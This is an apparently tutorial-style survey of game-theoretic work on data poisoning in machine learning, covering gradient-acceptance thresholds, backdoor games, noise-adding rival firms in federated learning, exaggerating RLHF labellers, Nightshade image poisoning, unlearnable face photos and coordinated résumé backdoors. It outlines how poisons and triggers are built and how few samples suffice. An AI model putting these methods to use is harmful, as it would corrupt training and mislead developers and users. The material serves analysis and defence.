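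The paper proves that with enough trials, the chosen threshold is close to the best one with high probability. In the tutorial's example, with thresholds between 2 and 8, getting within 1 point of the best payoff with 95% probability would take about 83,500 trials of each of 17 thresholds, or 1.4 million in all. This is a worst-case figure, and a second version of the algorithm saves trials by dropping thresholds that are clearly doing badly. However, the calculation also requires a limit on how sharply the collector's payoff can change with the threshold, and that limit depends partly on the attacker's payoff, which the collector doesn't know.

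*Learning from Acceptance* (2026) studies the related problem of how much payoff the collector loses while it is still trying bad thresholds. Both papers assume a myopic attacker, who maximizes its payoff in each round without considering later ones. A patient attacker could behave well at loose thresholds during the trials, then exploit the threshold that the collector settles on. The tutorial lists this as an open problem.

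### What the attacker knows

The early papers also assumed that the attacker draws its error from the same distribution whatever the true value is. A real attacker might want to distort some values more than others. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) proves that this freedom does not help the attacker within the model. Acceptance depends only on the difference between the two reports' errors, and the error of the midpoint depends only on their sum. Neither depends on the true value, so an attacker who uses different distributions for different values gets the same p and s as one who always uses the average of those distributions, and the equilibrium payoffs stay the same.

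The result holds because the payoffs depend only on acceptance and the average squared error. An attacker who profits from a wrong price on a particular day has a different payoff, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

The extension keeps the assumption that the attacker can't see the honest report. An attacker who could see it would place its own report exactly at the edge of the tolerance, and the collector would accept every time. This would even help the collector in the tutorial's example. The collector could go back to the strict rule, accept everything with a mean squared error of about 2.3, and earn 22.7 instead of 10.1. In the original game, the attacker has to guess, which leads to rejections that lower both sides' payoffs.

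### From reported values to training updates

The game of coding covers data poisoning only where contributors report values that the collector can compare. Training updates are one such case, because workers who calculate the gradient of the same loss for the same model should get nearly the same answer. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the method from single numbers to lists of numbers such as gradients. The method doesn't apply when people each submit different photographs or emails, because those contributions have no common true value to match.

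*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a whole training run. In each round, the collector sends out the current model and a threshold, and the workers send back gradients. If all the gradients are close enough, the collector combines them and updates the model. Otherwise, the round leaves the model unchanged.

The best threshold changes as training goes on. Early on, the true gradient is large, so an update with a lot of error still moves the model in roughly the right direction, and a loose threshold avoids wasted rounds. Near the end, the true gradient is small and the same error would outweigh it. VISTA therefore sets the threshold so that the expected squared error stays at a fixed multiple of the squared size of the gradient, which it estimates from earlier accepted updates. Once the threshold reaches its minimum of 2, VISTA shrinks each update instead.

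The researchers tested this with one honest worker and one attacker, using a small network on MNIST and a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10. In both tests, loose fixed thresholds made faster progress at first and strict ones improved more later. VISTA reached a lower training loss than the fixed thresholds. The paper reports training loss rather than accuracy on new images. It also proves that VISTA converges at the same rate as ordinary training in the long run, provided the collector knows the true size of the gradient at every step.

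The paper's most important limitation for attackers with goals of their own is that the attacker's errors must average out to zero. This follows from the assumption that the attacker is myopic and cares only about the size of the error. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor or reach a particular set of parameters would introduce errors in the same direction every round, each small enough for the collector to accept. The paper leaves such attackers to future work.

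### A backdoor game that rewards scrapping the model

An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the whole model to be accepted, because a developer won't use one that does badly on ordinary inputs. *Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) describes clean accuracy as a goal that both players share. The attacker in the paper adds a faint pattern to training images of the digit 3 and leaves the labels correct, so that the model learns to read any digit with that pattern as a 3. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images, but subtracting too much damages the images and makes the model's answers worse.

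The attacker chooses how strong to make the pattern and the defender chooses how much to subtract. The payoffs are

$$u_A = \begin{cases} \text{attack success rate} & \text{if clean accuracy is above 90\%} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad u_D = -u_A.$$

The attacker's payoff makes sense, since a backdoor in a discarded model is useless to the attacker. But because the game is zero-sum, the defender also gets 0 from a discarded model, and 0 is the defender's highest possible payoff. The game therefore leaves out the shared interest in accuracy. A defender who ruins the model does as well as one who blocks the attack completely, and better than one who keeps an excellent model with a slight weakness.

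In the simplest version of the game, the researchers computed equilibria for 11 poisoning rates in each of three settings, and accuracy was below 90% in 11 of the 33 equilibria. In one of these, the attacker poisoned 5% of the 3s with the weakest pattern available. The defender responded with the strongest subtraction available, and accuracy fell to 81%, compared with 99% for a clean model. Kallas and colleagues describe a similar case as the defender "winning the game by not deploying a non-performing model".

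The threat that the defender avoids in this way may also be smaller than it looks. The reported attack success rate is about 10% at most of the other equilibria. At one of them, the rate on clean images is 10%, but the model classifies 97.8% of those images correctly, so it can't be misreading 10% of the other digits as 3s. The rate apparently includes images that actually show a 3, which make up about a tenth of the dataset. If so, the loss that the defender avoids by scrapping models comes mostly from correct answers.

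A general-sum version would give the defender some benefit from a working model. Suppose a model that passes the accuracy test is worth 1 to the defender, minus harm from the backdoor equal to twice the attack success rate. The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate, and a discarded model is worth 0 to both sides. A model with an attack success rate of 11% is then worth 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 to the defender and 0.11 to the attacker. Both prefer it to a discarded model, so the defender no longer has a reason to ruin its own system.

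Unlike the loss from screening, this benefit depends on both players' actions (the strength of the pattern and the amount of subtraction), so the usual conversion to zero-sum form can't remove it. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that their game doesn't fully capture cases where both sides lose, such as when a defence degrades the whole system, and they plan to study non-zero-sum versions.

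## Contributors who will also use the trained model

Contributors who will use the trained model have a reason to care how good it is, unlike those who are simply paid for accepted data. They want it to work well for them, though not necessarily for anyone else. Examples are firms that train a model together while competing for the same customers, and people whose ratings shape a chatbot they also use.

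### Rival firms

Several banks could train a better fraud detector on their combined records than any of them could alone, but each bank would also like its rivals' detectors to be worse than its own. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, model it as a game between N firms. Each firm sends an update to a server, which averages the updates and sends back the result. If e_i is the squared error of firm i's final model, the firm's reward is

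$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j \;-\; \lambda\, e_i.$$

The first part is the rivals' average error, which the firm wants to be high. The second part is the firm's own error multiplied by λ, a positive number that sets how cooperative the firm is. When λ is near zero, the firm cares almost only about damaging its rivals, and its concern shifts almost entirely to its own model as λ becomes very large.

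If every firm has the same λ, their rewards add up to (1 − λ) times the sum of all the errors. When λ = 1, the total is always zero, so two such firms are pure opponents. When λ is above 1, the total rises as the models improve, so the firms can gain jointly from better models. When λ is below 1, the total is highest when every model's error is as large as possible.

### Why honesty fails

In the simplest version of the game, the firms play one round and want to estimate one number, such as the average loss from a fraudulent payment. Suppose there are three firms and each firm's estimate has an expected squared error of 12. Their errors are independent, so the average of three honest reports has an expected squared error of 4.

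Suppose one firm secretly adds a random number to its report. If the number is 6, the shared average rises by 2. The rivals use the wrong average, but the firm subtracts 2 and recovers the correct one. If the mean square of its random numbers is 36, the rivals' error rises from 4 to 8 while the firm's own error stays at 4. The firm's reward rises by 4 whatever λ is, so even a firm that cares a hundred times more about its own model than about its rivals' models gains by cheating.

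The rivals can protect themselves by giving some weight β to their own estimates and only 1 − β to the shared one. Write v for the expected squared error of a firm's own estimate and α_j² for the mean square of the noise that firm j adds. Dorner and colleagues show that, if the firms add only random noise,

$$e_i = (1-\beta_i)^2\left(\frac{v}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j^2\right) + \beta_i^2\, v + 2\beta_i(1-\beta_i)\,\frac{v}{N}.$$

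The firm's own noise, α_i, does not appear in the formula, so corrupting the shared result does not hurt the firm. In the example, the rivals' best choice is β = ⅓, which reduces their error from 8 to about 6.7. The rivals would ignore the shared result completely only if the noise were infinite. As long as they give it any weight, the cheating firm gains by adding more noise, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which all the firms' distortions are finite.

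The collapse happens only if firms can add unlimited noise. Dorner and colleagues also consider a cap on the noise, since a firm may not dare to send a report far outside the normal range. If the mean square of the noise can't exceed 12 in the example, every firm adds the maximum, puts a weight of ¼ on its own estimate and ends up with an error of 6. That is worse than the 4 they would get if they were all honest but much better than the 12 they would each get alone. In practice, a firm can achieve the equivalent of moderate noise simply by leaving a random part of its data out of its update.

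### Payments that restore honesty

Dorner and colleagues borrow a remedy from peer prediction, a method for getting honest ratings when nobody can check them. It pays raters according to how well their ratings help to predict other people's. Here the server charges each firm for the distance between its report m_i and the average report m̄, and shares out the money among the other firms:

$$p_i = C\left(\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert^2\right)$$

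In the example, the cheating firm's noise raises its own expected squared distance from the average by 16 and each rival's by 4, because the noise also moves the average. The firm's net payment therefore rises by 12C. It gains 4 from the damage, so cheating doesn't pay if C is more than ⅓. For N firms, honesty is an equilibrium if

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}.$$

With ten firms, C needs to be only a little above 0.0125, because one firm's noise barely changes the average but pushes that firm's report away from it. With two firms, no value of C works, because their reports are always equally far from the average and their payments cancel.

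At the honest equilibrium, each firm's expected payment is zero, and the server breaks even. A firm does better by joining than by working alone if λ is above N/(N − 1)², which is 0.75 for three firms and about 0.12 for ten. Dishonest equilibria also exist, but Dorner and colleagues argue that firms would struggle to coordinate on one.

The condition on C does not contain λ, so the server doesn't need to know how much each firm cares about its own model. But it does need to know how much money damage to rivals is worth to a firm. In the formula, one unit of rivals' error is worth one unit of money, so if a firm would earn $1,000 from each unit of error, C has to be a thousand times higher.

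### Noise as a punishment

If the firms can't or won't exchange money, the server can punish a suspicious report by adding noise to the result it sends back to that firm. The noise has a mean square of C times the squared distance between the firm's report and the average. This punishment works by increasing the firm's own error, so here λ does matter, and C must be more than 1/(λ(N − 1)² − 1).

Dorner and colleagues originally claimed that this was enough. They found a mistake when they used a language model to try to formalise the paper in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A firm that relies entirely on its own data doesn't care how noisy the server's answer is, so it can add unlimited noise and ruin the result for everyone else. The corrected theorem requires every firm to put at least some weight on the shared result, or more exactly that

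$$\beta_i < 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C\lambda\,(N-1)^2(1+C)}}.$$

A higher C relaxes this limit but increases honest firms' error, because their reports also differ from the average by chance. With ten firms, λ = 1 and C = 0.025, an honest firm's error is about 12% of what it would be alone, close to the 10% it would get from honest sharing without punishment. However, the theorem then covers only firms that put less than 31% of the weight on their own data. At C = 1, it covers firms that put up to 92% of the weight on their own data, but an honest firm's error rises to 55% of what it would be alone.

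### Tests on handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in training over many rounds, large enough payments can make each firm's best amount of noise arbitrarily small. The proof requires a loss with a single minimum and firms that choose their noise levels in advance. Like the convergence proof for VISTA, it covers only noise that averages out to zero. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) makes honest sharing an approximate equilibrium without restricting the kind of lie.

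The team also tested the payments on neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. They used FeMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by 3,597 people, and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Each writer acted as a separate participant, and a third of the writers added noise to their updates. Without noise, the models reached 86% accuracy on FeMNIST and 68% on the tweets. A noise level of 9 raised the test loss by 0.042 on FeMNIST, and a noise level of 5 raised it by 0.079 on the tweets.

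With large enough payments, the noisy writers did best by adding almost no noise. The reward in these tests was the final model's loss minus the payments, so the writers gained nothing from a good model. That makes the result more impressive, though it still assumes a fixed exchange rate between damage to the model and money.

Most honest writers paid little. On FeMNIST, 90% of them paid less than 0.006 on average even at C = 0.0002, four times a level that already made heavy noise unprofitable. On the tweets, 90% paid less than 0.034 at C = 0.002. The rest could pay more simply because their data were unusual. Dorner and colleagues recommend the scheme only for firms, and warn that participants with unusual data may decide not to join, even though a model may need their data most.

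### Firms that care only about their own accuracy

Participants can have a reason to cheat even when they aren't competing. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024), they don't mind how well the others do, but their data differ and each wants a model that suits its own data.

In one example, four participants jointly choose a number x, and their losses are x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. Honest training minimises the average loss at x = 1.25. If the participant whose loss is x² triples its updates, training ends at about 0.94. That participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the participant who wanted x = 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

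Chakarov and colleagues charge participants for sending larger updates than the others and again share out the money. They prove that, if everyone else is honest, a participant's best response is close to honesty. In tests with three participants, the payments removed the gain from exaggeration on FeMNIST and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare. On a set of tweets, exaggeration barely helped even without the payments. Like the rule for rival firms, this one may charge honest participants whose updates are large because their data is unusual.

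### Labellers who exaggerate

Exaggeration also pays when people rate the answers of a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to estimate a reward function, which scores answers by how much people like them, and trains the model to give answers with high scores. The standard formula for a labeller's choice is

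$$P(\text{chooses answer 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}},$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the labeller's own scores for the two answers. A labeller whose scores differ by 0.4 chooses the better answer about 60% of the time, and one whose scores differ by 3 does so about 95% of the time. Labellers can therefore make a mild preference look strong by choosing more consistently than they really would.

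*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A scores ½ for brevity and ½ for sources, while answer B scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for sources. If both labellers are honest, A has a total score of 1 and B has ¾, so the model learns to give A.

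But suppose the labeller who likes brevity also pretends to dislike sources as much as the other labeller likes them. Then the total for A falls to ½, the total for B stays at ¾, and the model learns to give B. The liar's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the other labeller's falls from ½ to 0.

A single labeller can do much more harm than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about, and the labellers' total satisfaction falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The case is extreme because the other labellers' preferences are so weak that one liar can outweigh them all combined.

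*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators have these incentives once they understand how the developer combines their answers. They don't need special access to influence the model. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), one ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes changed a feedback-trained model's behaviour for all its users.

### What strategyproofness costs

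A feedback method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction.

The proof turns a feedback method into a voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A rule that uses chance can only mix rules of these two kinds. Suppose nine labellers value answer B at 1 and answer A at almost nothing, while a tenth values A at 1 and B at 0.99. A rule that always follows the tenth labeller picks A, for a total value of about 1, although B would give 9.99. More data wouldn't help, because the rule already has everyone's preferences as input.

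This is a worst case that allows any combination of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making assumptions about the preferences and what the model can do.

### The median remedy

The method first estimates separately how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across labellers for each feature and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable values within the margins.

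Using the median removes a labeller's reason to exaggerate. Suppose a labeller likes answers with sources but the median labeller dislikes them. Claiming to like them ten times as much doesn't change the median, and claiming to dislike them could only move it further from what the labeller wants. If the average were used instead, the exaggeration would pull the result toward the labeller's preference.

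The method relies on three main assumptions. A labeller's score for an answer must be a weighted sum of known features. Each labeller must compare a wide enough range of answers. And the model must be able to vary every feature independently, for example by combining any amount of brevity with any number of sources. The two-answer example violates the last assumption because the model can gain brevity only by giving up sources.

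Estimation errors still leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If all k labellers are honest, the loss in average satisfaction is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. If the number of labellers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

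The first term shrinks as k grows because the proof assumes that the median of many labellers' preferences approaches their average. This is true if the preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60 out of 100 labellers mildly dislike jokes, valuing them at −1, and 40 love them, valuing them at 3. The average is 0.6, so jokes would raise total satisfaction. But the median is −1, and it stays there if more labellers are added in the same proportions, so the model leaves jokes out.

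Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, even when the preference is slight. Nobody can then exaggerate, because every choice already counts in full. On average, the resulting model behaves as if it picked a random labeller for each question and gave that person's favourite answer. The result requires the training questions to resemble those users will ask. It also concerns a model that varies its answers in proportion to the votes, whereas the model in the two-answer example always gives the top-scoring answer.

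This method also ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare has no limit in the worst case, where a small group with a very strong preference faces a large majority with a weak one. They found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because this pattern did not occur there.

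### Comparison with outlier filtering

A filter that discards extreme contributions limits the harm a lie can do, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In the filtering games, the attacker places poison just inside the filter's cutoff, and a rival firm can do the same with its noise. With payments, contributors pay more the further their data is from the average, so there is no cutoff within which they can distort it without penalty.

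Robust averaging has the same weakness as filtering. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the average with a median on FeMNIST, firms could still do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so they had a reason to add it. The payments also worked with the median.

Another popular replacement for the average is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note that no minority can move it arbitrarily far, as it could an average. But they prove that a participant can gain by lying about several features at once, and that the relative gain has no upper limit in the worst case.

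Methods that remove contributors' reason to lie have drawbacks. Payments require a contract and a way to collect the money. A group of banks could arrange this, but a chatbot company could hardly impose it on anonymous users. Using the median requires no payments but can produce a model that people like less.

If the developer can check answers later, it can instead give more weight to people who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that such a scheme keeps workers honest when they report things like traffic jams, which can later be checked against road sensors. In the same setting, a median keeps losing accuracy because it never gives more weight to the best worker. Their scheme can't help with matters of taste, where there is nothing to check.

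### Collusion

The payments deter a firm acting alone, but Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough group could shift the average towards its own false reports and so pay less. Their formula shows how fast the protection weakens. Suppose k of the N firms add the same number to their reports and tell each other, so that each of them can subtract the effect. Cheating is then unprofitable only if

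$$C > \frac{k^2}{N(N-2k)}.$$

| Colluding firms out of ten | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | No value is enough |

If six firms colluded, the four honest firms would be further from the average and would pay the cheats. Setting C high enough to deter four firms from colluding would multiply the payments that honest firms make to each other by chance by 64.

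Other peer-prediction schemes have similar thresholds. In a 100-participant example from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), a group needs at least 28 members to profit from lying under a logarithmic scoring rule. The survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible.

Two people may be enough to manipulate the median method. Suppose a developer can include or leave out jokes and technical detail, and three labellers value them as follows:

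| Labeller | Jokes | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 |

Each labeller gains these amounts if the model includes the feature and loses them if it doesn't. The median is −1 for both features, so an honest vote leaves both out. Ana and Ben then get −2 each, and Cleo gets 2. If Ana and Ben both claim to like both features, the model includes them, Ana and Ben get 2 each, and Cleo gets −2. Neither could have achieved this alone. With only one feature, Ana and Ben would have no votes to trade, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the median then resists lying by groups as well as by individuals.

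In this example the deal raises total satisfaction from −2 to 2, because it lets Ana and Ben act on their strongest preferences. If Cleo disliked both features five times as much, the same deal would lower the total from 6 to −6.

### Participants who are simply malicious

A malicious participant wants the model to fail and has no use for it. Payments can still deter such a participant, as in the FeMNIST tests, but only if the damage is worth less to them than the money. Someone backed by a hostile government might accept any financial loss to cause that damage.

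In that case the payments at least compensate the other firms. With ten firms, raising C from 0.0125 to 0.1125 would pay each honest firm enough on average to cover the increase in its own error, if a unit of error costs it one unit of money. This works only if the server can collect from the attacker.

Punishing participants with noise does not protect against those who don't need the shared result, because they can ignore the punishment. An attempted proof in Lean exposed this loophole.

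*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) studies a payment rule that rewards participants for classifiers that agree with other people's in a suitable way. Even if just under half of the participants are purely adversarial, honesty remains worthwhile for the others, provided they have the best possible classifier. This result concerns only what the honest participants report, so the developer still has to deal with the harmful reports.

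The median handles malice better because it limits one person's influence, whatever their motive. If one of eleven labellers is malicious, their vote can decide whether the model includes jokes, but only when the other ten are split five to five. A malicious labeller can therefore do harm only on closely contested features, where about half of the others would have been unhappy with either result.

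## Data owners and user groups who poison to protect themselves or to bargain

Unlike rival firms and paid labellers, many artists and photographers never agreed to take part in training. Companies copied their pictures from the web without asking. Some of these owners now alter their pictures so that training on them fails, and some groups of users coordinate the data they supply to get better treatment from a platform. Both object to how somebody uses their data. An illustrator who competes with image generators might be glad to see one fail, but a person who only wants a company not to use their photographs gains nothing from a worse model.

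### Glaze and Nightshade

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from pictures paired with captions. Anyone can fine-tune a copy of such a model on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist and produce new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, is designed to prevent this. The survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) outlines its three steps. The program picks a different style, redraws the artist's picture in it, and computes a faint change to the original that makes the model's internal features resemble those of the redrawn version. The picture still looks like the original to a person, but a model that trains on it learns the wrong style. Glaze works only if most of the pictures in the fine-tuning set are protected. For older work already online, *Glaze* (2023) recommends that artists rely on opt-outs and removal requests.

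Nightshade, from the same laboratory, targets the base model that everyone uses. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe how an owner could corrupt the word "dog". The owner picks an unrelated concept, such as "cat", and has an open image generator draw a typical one. The owner then takes a real photograph of a dog, with a caption that is clearly about dogs, and looks for a small change δ that solves

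$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x + \delta) - F(x^{a}) \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < p.$$

Here x is the dog photograph, xᵃ is the generated cat, F computes the features the model uses, and p is the largest change people would overlook. A model that trains on enough of these photographs draws cats when users ask for dogs.

Shan and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion XL with 100,000 new pictures and 100 poisoned ones for a single concept. The updated model then failed to draw that concept 85% of the time, compared with less than 8% for a clean model. Closely related concepts, such as "puppy" when "dog" was poisoned, failed 76% of the time, but the damage did not spread to distant concepts. When the team poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, all the model's pictures became worse than those of a generator from 2017. Owners who each wanted to protect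 one subject could therefore wreck a model together without intending to.

A hundred pictures were enough because the update contained few clean pictures of each concept. In models trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million pictures, about 0.1% of the captions mention dogs. If the 2% figure holds at that scale, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 pictures. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models needed only about 250 documents at any scale, probably because clean data rarely contain the trigger. Nightshade needs more because it has to outweigh all the clean pictures of dogs.

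### Unlearnable photographs

Fawkes and LowKey apply a similar idea to faces. They alter a user's photographs so that a face-recognition model associates that person with features that unaltered photographs don't have. The model should then fail to recognise the person in a picture from a security camera. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools on a standard model. Its error rate was 55–77% for people who had altered all their online photographs and 8% for everyone else. A different method, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), cut recognition of protected people to 8%, half the rate with an earlier method.

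Many of these methods need a long computation that the owner has to repeat when new photographs arrive. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, instead train a neural network g that takes in a photograph and returns the change to make. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the owner leads by choosing the network's parameters ω, and the developer follows by training a classifier with parameters θ on the altered photographs:

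$$\max_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[L_a(x, y;\, \theta^{*})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[L_c(x + g_{\omega}(x),\, y;\, \theta)\big]$$

This version keeps the two sides' losses separate, unlike the zero-sum shortcut that Lu and colleagues accept for unlearnable data. Training rarely finds the exact minimum, so the owner also plans for the least damaged model among those that come close. Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the parameters stay within fixed limits and the losses vary smoothly enough.

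If L_a, the owner's measure of damage, is the usual classification loss, it has no upper limit. The owner's algorithm can then keep raising it by making the classifier ever more confident in one wrong answer, and the calculation becomes unstable. Liu and colleagues instead use a measure that has a maximum. With ten classes, the measure peaks when the classifier rules out the right answer and gives each of the nine wrong ones a probability of 1/9. Once the owner has trained the network, it needs only a single pass to protect a photograph, including one it has never processed before.

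The equilibrium is the owner's best choice against a developer who trains as the formula assumes. Liu and colleagues also solve the game for a developer who uses adversarial training, which adds worst-case distortions to the pictures during training and undoes many older kinds of protection. But a real developer has other options, such as cleaning the pictures first or adding unaltered ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a few new unaltered samples can destroy the protection from existing methods.

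### Users who act together

One user of a large platform supplies too little data to change its model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, ask how many users would have to coordinate. Suppose freelancers add a rare symbol to their résumés and label themselves web developers, so that the platform's model learns to treat the symbol as a sign of that skill. (This is a backdoor, with the symbol as the trigger.) If the group makes up a share α of the data, its success rate S on résumés containing the symbol satisfies

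$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi - \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how much more likely another label is than the one the group wants on such résumés, and ε measures how far the firm's model is from the best possible one. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the symbol, Δ is 1 and the model is optimal, a group of about 0.1% of users is enough for 90% success. A worse model weakens the guarantee, so a firm that trains its model well makes it easier for the group to succeed.

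Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that assigned each one up to ten skills. Changing both text and labels gave the group consistent control with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But freelancers may not be able to change their labels. When only people who already had the wanted label added the symbol, about 10% of them had to take part, or 1–5% of all the training data depending on the skill. The model then listed the skill but did not reliably rank it first.

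Organising even a small group can be difficult, because people may prefer to let others do the work. Suppose each member gives up c to join, and outsiders get a share γ of the members' benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate S(α) exceeds c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the success rate must exceed 40% before anyone has a selfish reason to join, and above that, everyone does. If outsiders get the full benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join, however large the group is. That could easily happen in the résumé example, since anyone who hears about the symbol can add it after the model has learned it.

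A platform may also face several groups at once. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on each group's success that depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align. A group can calculate its own limit with only partial knowledge of the other groups.

The firm in Hardt and colleagues' model trains on whatever data it receives. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers a firm that trains with differential privacy. This protection weakens as more records change, so it should limit the influence of small groups more than that of large ones.

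### An exclusion game

A hypothetical game shows what an owner and a trainer (the developer who wants the data) could gain from an agreement. The trainer gets 2 from using clean work, −3 from using poisoned work and 0 from excluding it. The owner gets −4 if the trainer uses clean work, −1 for poisoning the work, whether or not the trainer uses it, and 0 if the trainer excludes clean work.

| | Owner leaves work clean | Owner poisons |
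|---|---|---|
| **Trainer uses the work** | 2, −4 | −3, −1 |
| **Trainer excludes it** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the work is clean, the trainer uses it, which gives the owner a reason to poison it. The trainer then excludes it, and the owner no longer has a reason to poison it. In the mixed equilibrium, the trainer uses the work with probability ¼, so the owner's expected loss from leaving it clean is ¼ × 4 = 1, the same as from poisoning it. The owner poisons the work with probability ⅖, so the trainer's expected payoff from using it is ⅗ × 2 − ⅖ × 3 = 0, the same as from excluding it. The trainer therefore averages 0 and the owner −1.

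If the trainer makes a binding promise to exclude the work, the owner stops poisoning and both get 0. The owner gains 1 and the trainer loses nothing.

The trainer doesn't gain anything either, and it would do better with a different commitment. If it could credibly commit to using the work slightly less than a quarter of the time, the owner would still leave the work clean. The trainer would then average almost 0.5 and the owner about −1. To get such a trainer to exclude the work entirely, the owner would have to pay it between 0.5 and 1.

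A trainer's promise to exclude an owner's data is also hard to enforce. Once the owner trusts the promise and stops poisoning, the trainer can gain 2 by breaking it. Shan and colleagues point out that compliance with opt-out lists is voluntary and that outsiders have no reliable way to detect violations. Poisoning is useful to owners partly because it doesn't require the trainer's cooperation.

Nightshade's developers hope that trainers will license the work they use. Their stated goal is to make training on unlicensed data more expensive rather than to break models (MediaNama, 2024). With the payoffs in the table, no licence fee would suit both sides, because the trainer would pay at most 2 for work whose use costs the owner 4. If its use cost the owner only 1.5, a fee of 1.75 would leave each side with 0.25, compared with 0 for the trainer and −1 for the owner without an agreement.

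### The trainer moves last

In the game, the trainer can't tell whether the work contains poison. A trainer that could detect poison but not remove it would use clean work and exclude poisoned work, so the owner would always poison and get −1 instead of −4. Shan and colleagues likewise argue that Nightshade would still act as a "do-not-train" filter if developers learned to detect it. *Data Leverage* (2020) also notes that if the company finds and deletes the poison, poisoning becomes a data strike, in which users withhold their data.

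If the trainer can remove the poison with little effort, the owner is worse off than if they had done nothing. The trainer uses the cleaned work, and the owner loses 4 from that use, plus the 1 they spent on poisoning.

Time favours the trainer, because an owner has to choose the alteration before posting a picture and can't change a copy that a trainer has already collected, while the trainer can wait for better methods. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes, which appeared in July 2020, failed against a face-recognition model published the following March. LowKey withstood that model but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. Neither model's designers had Fawkes or LowKey in mind.

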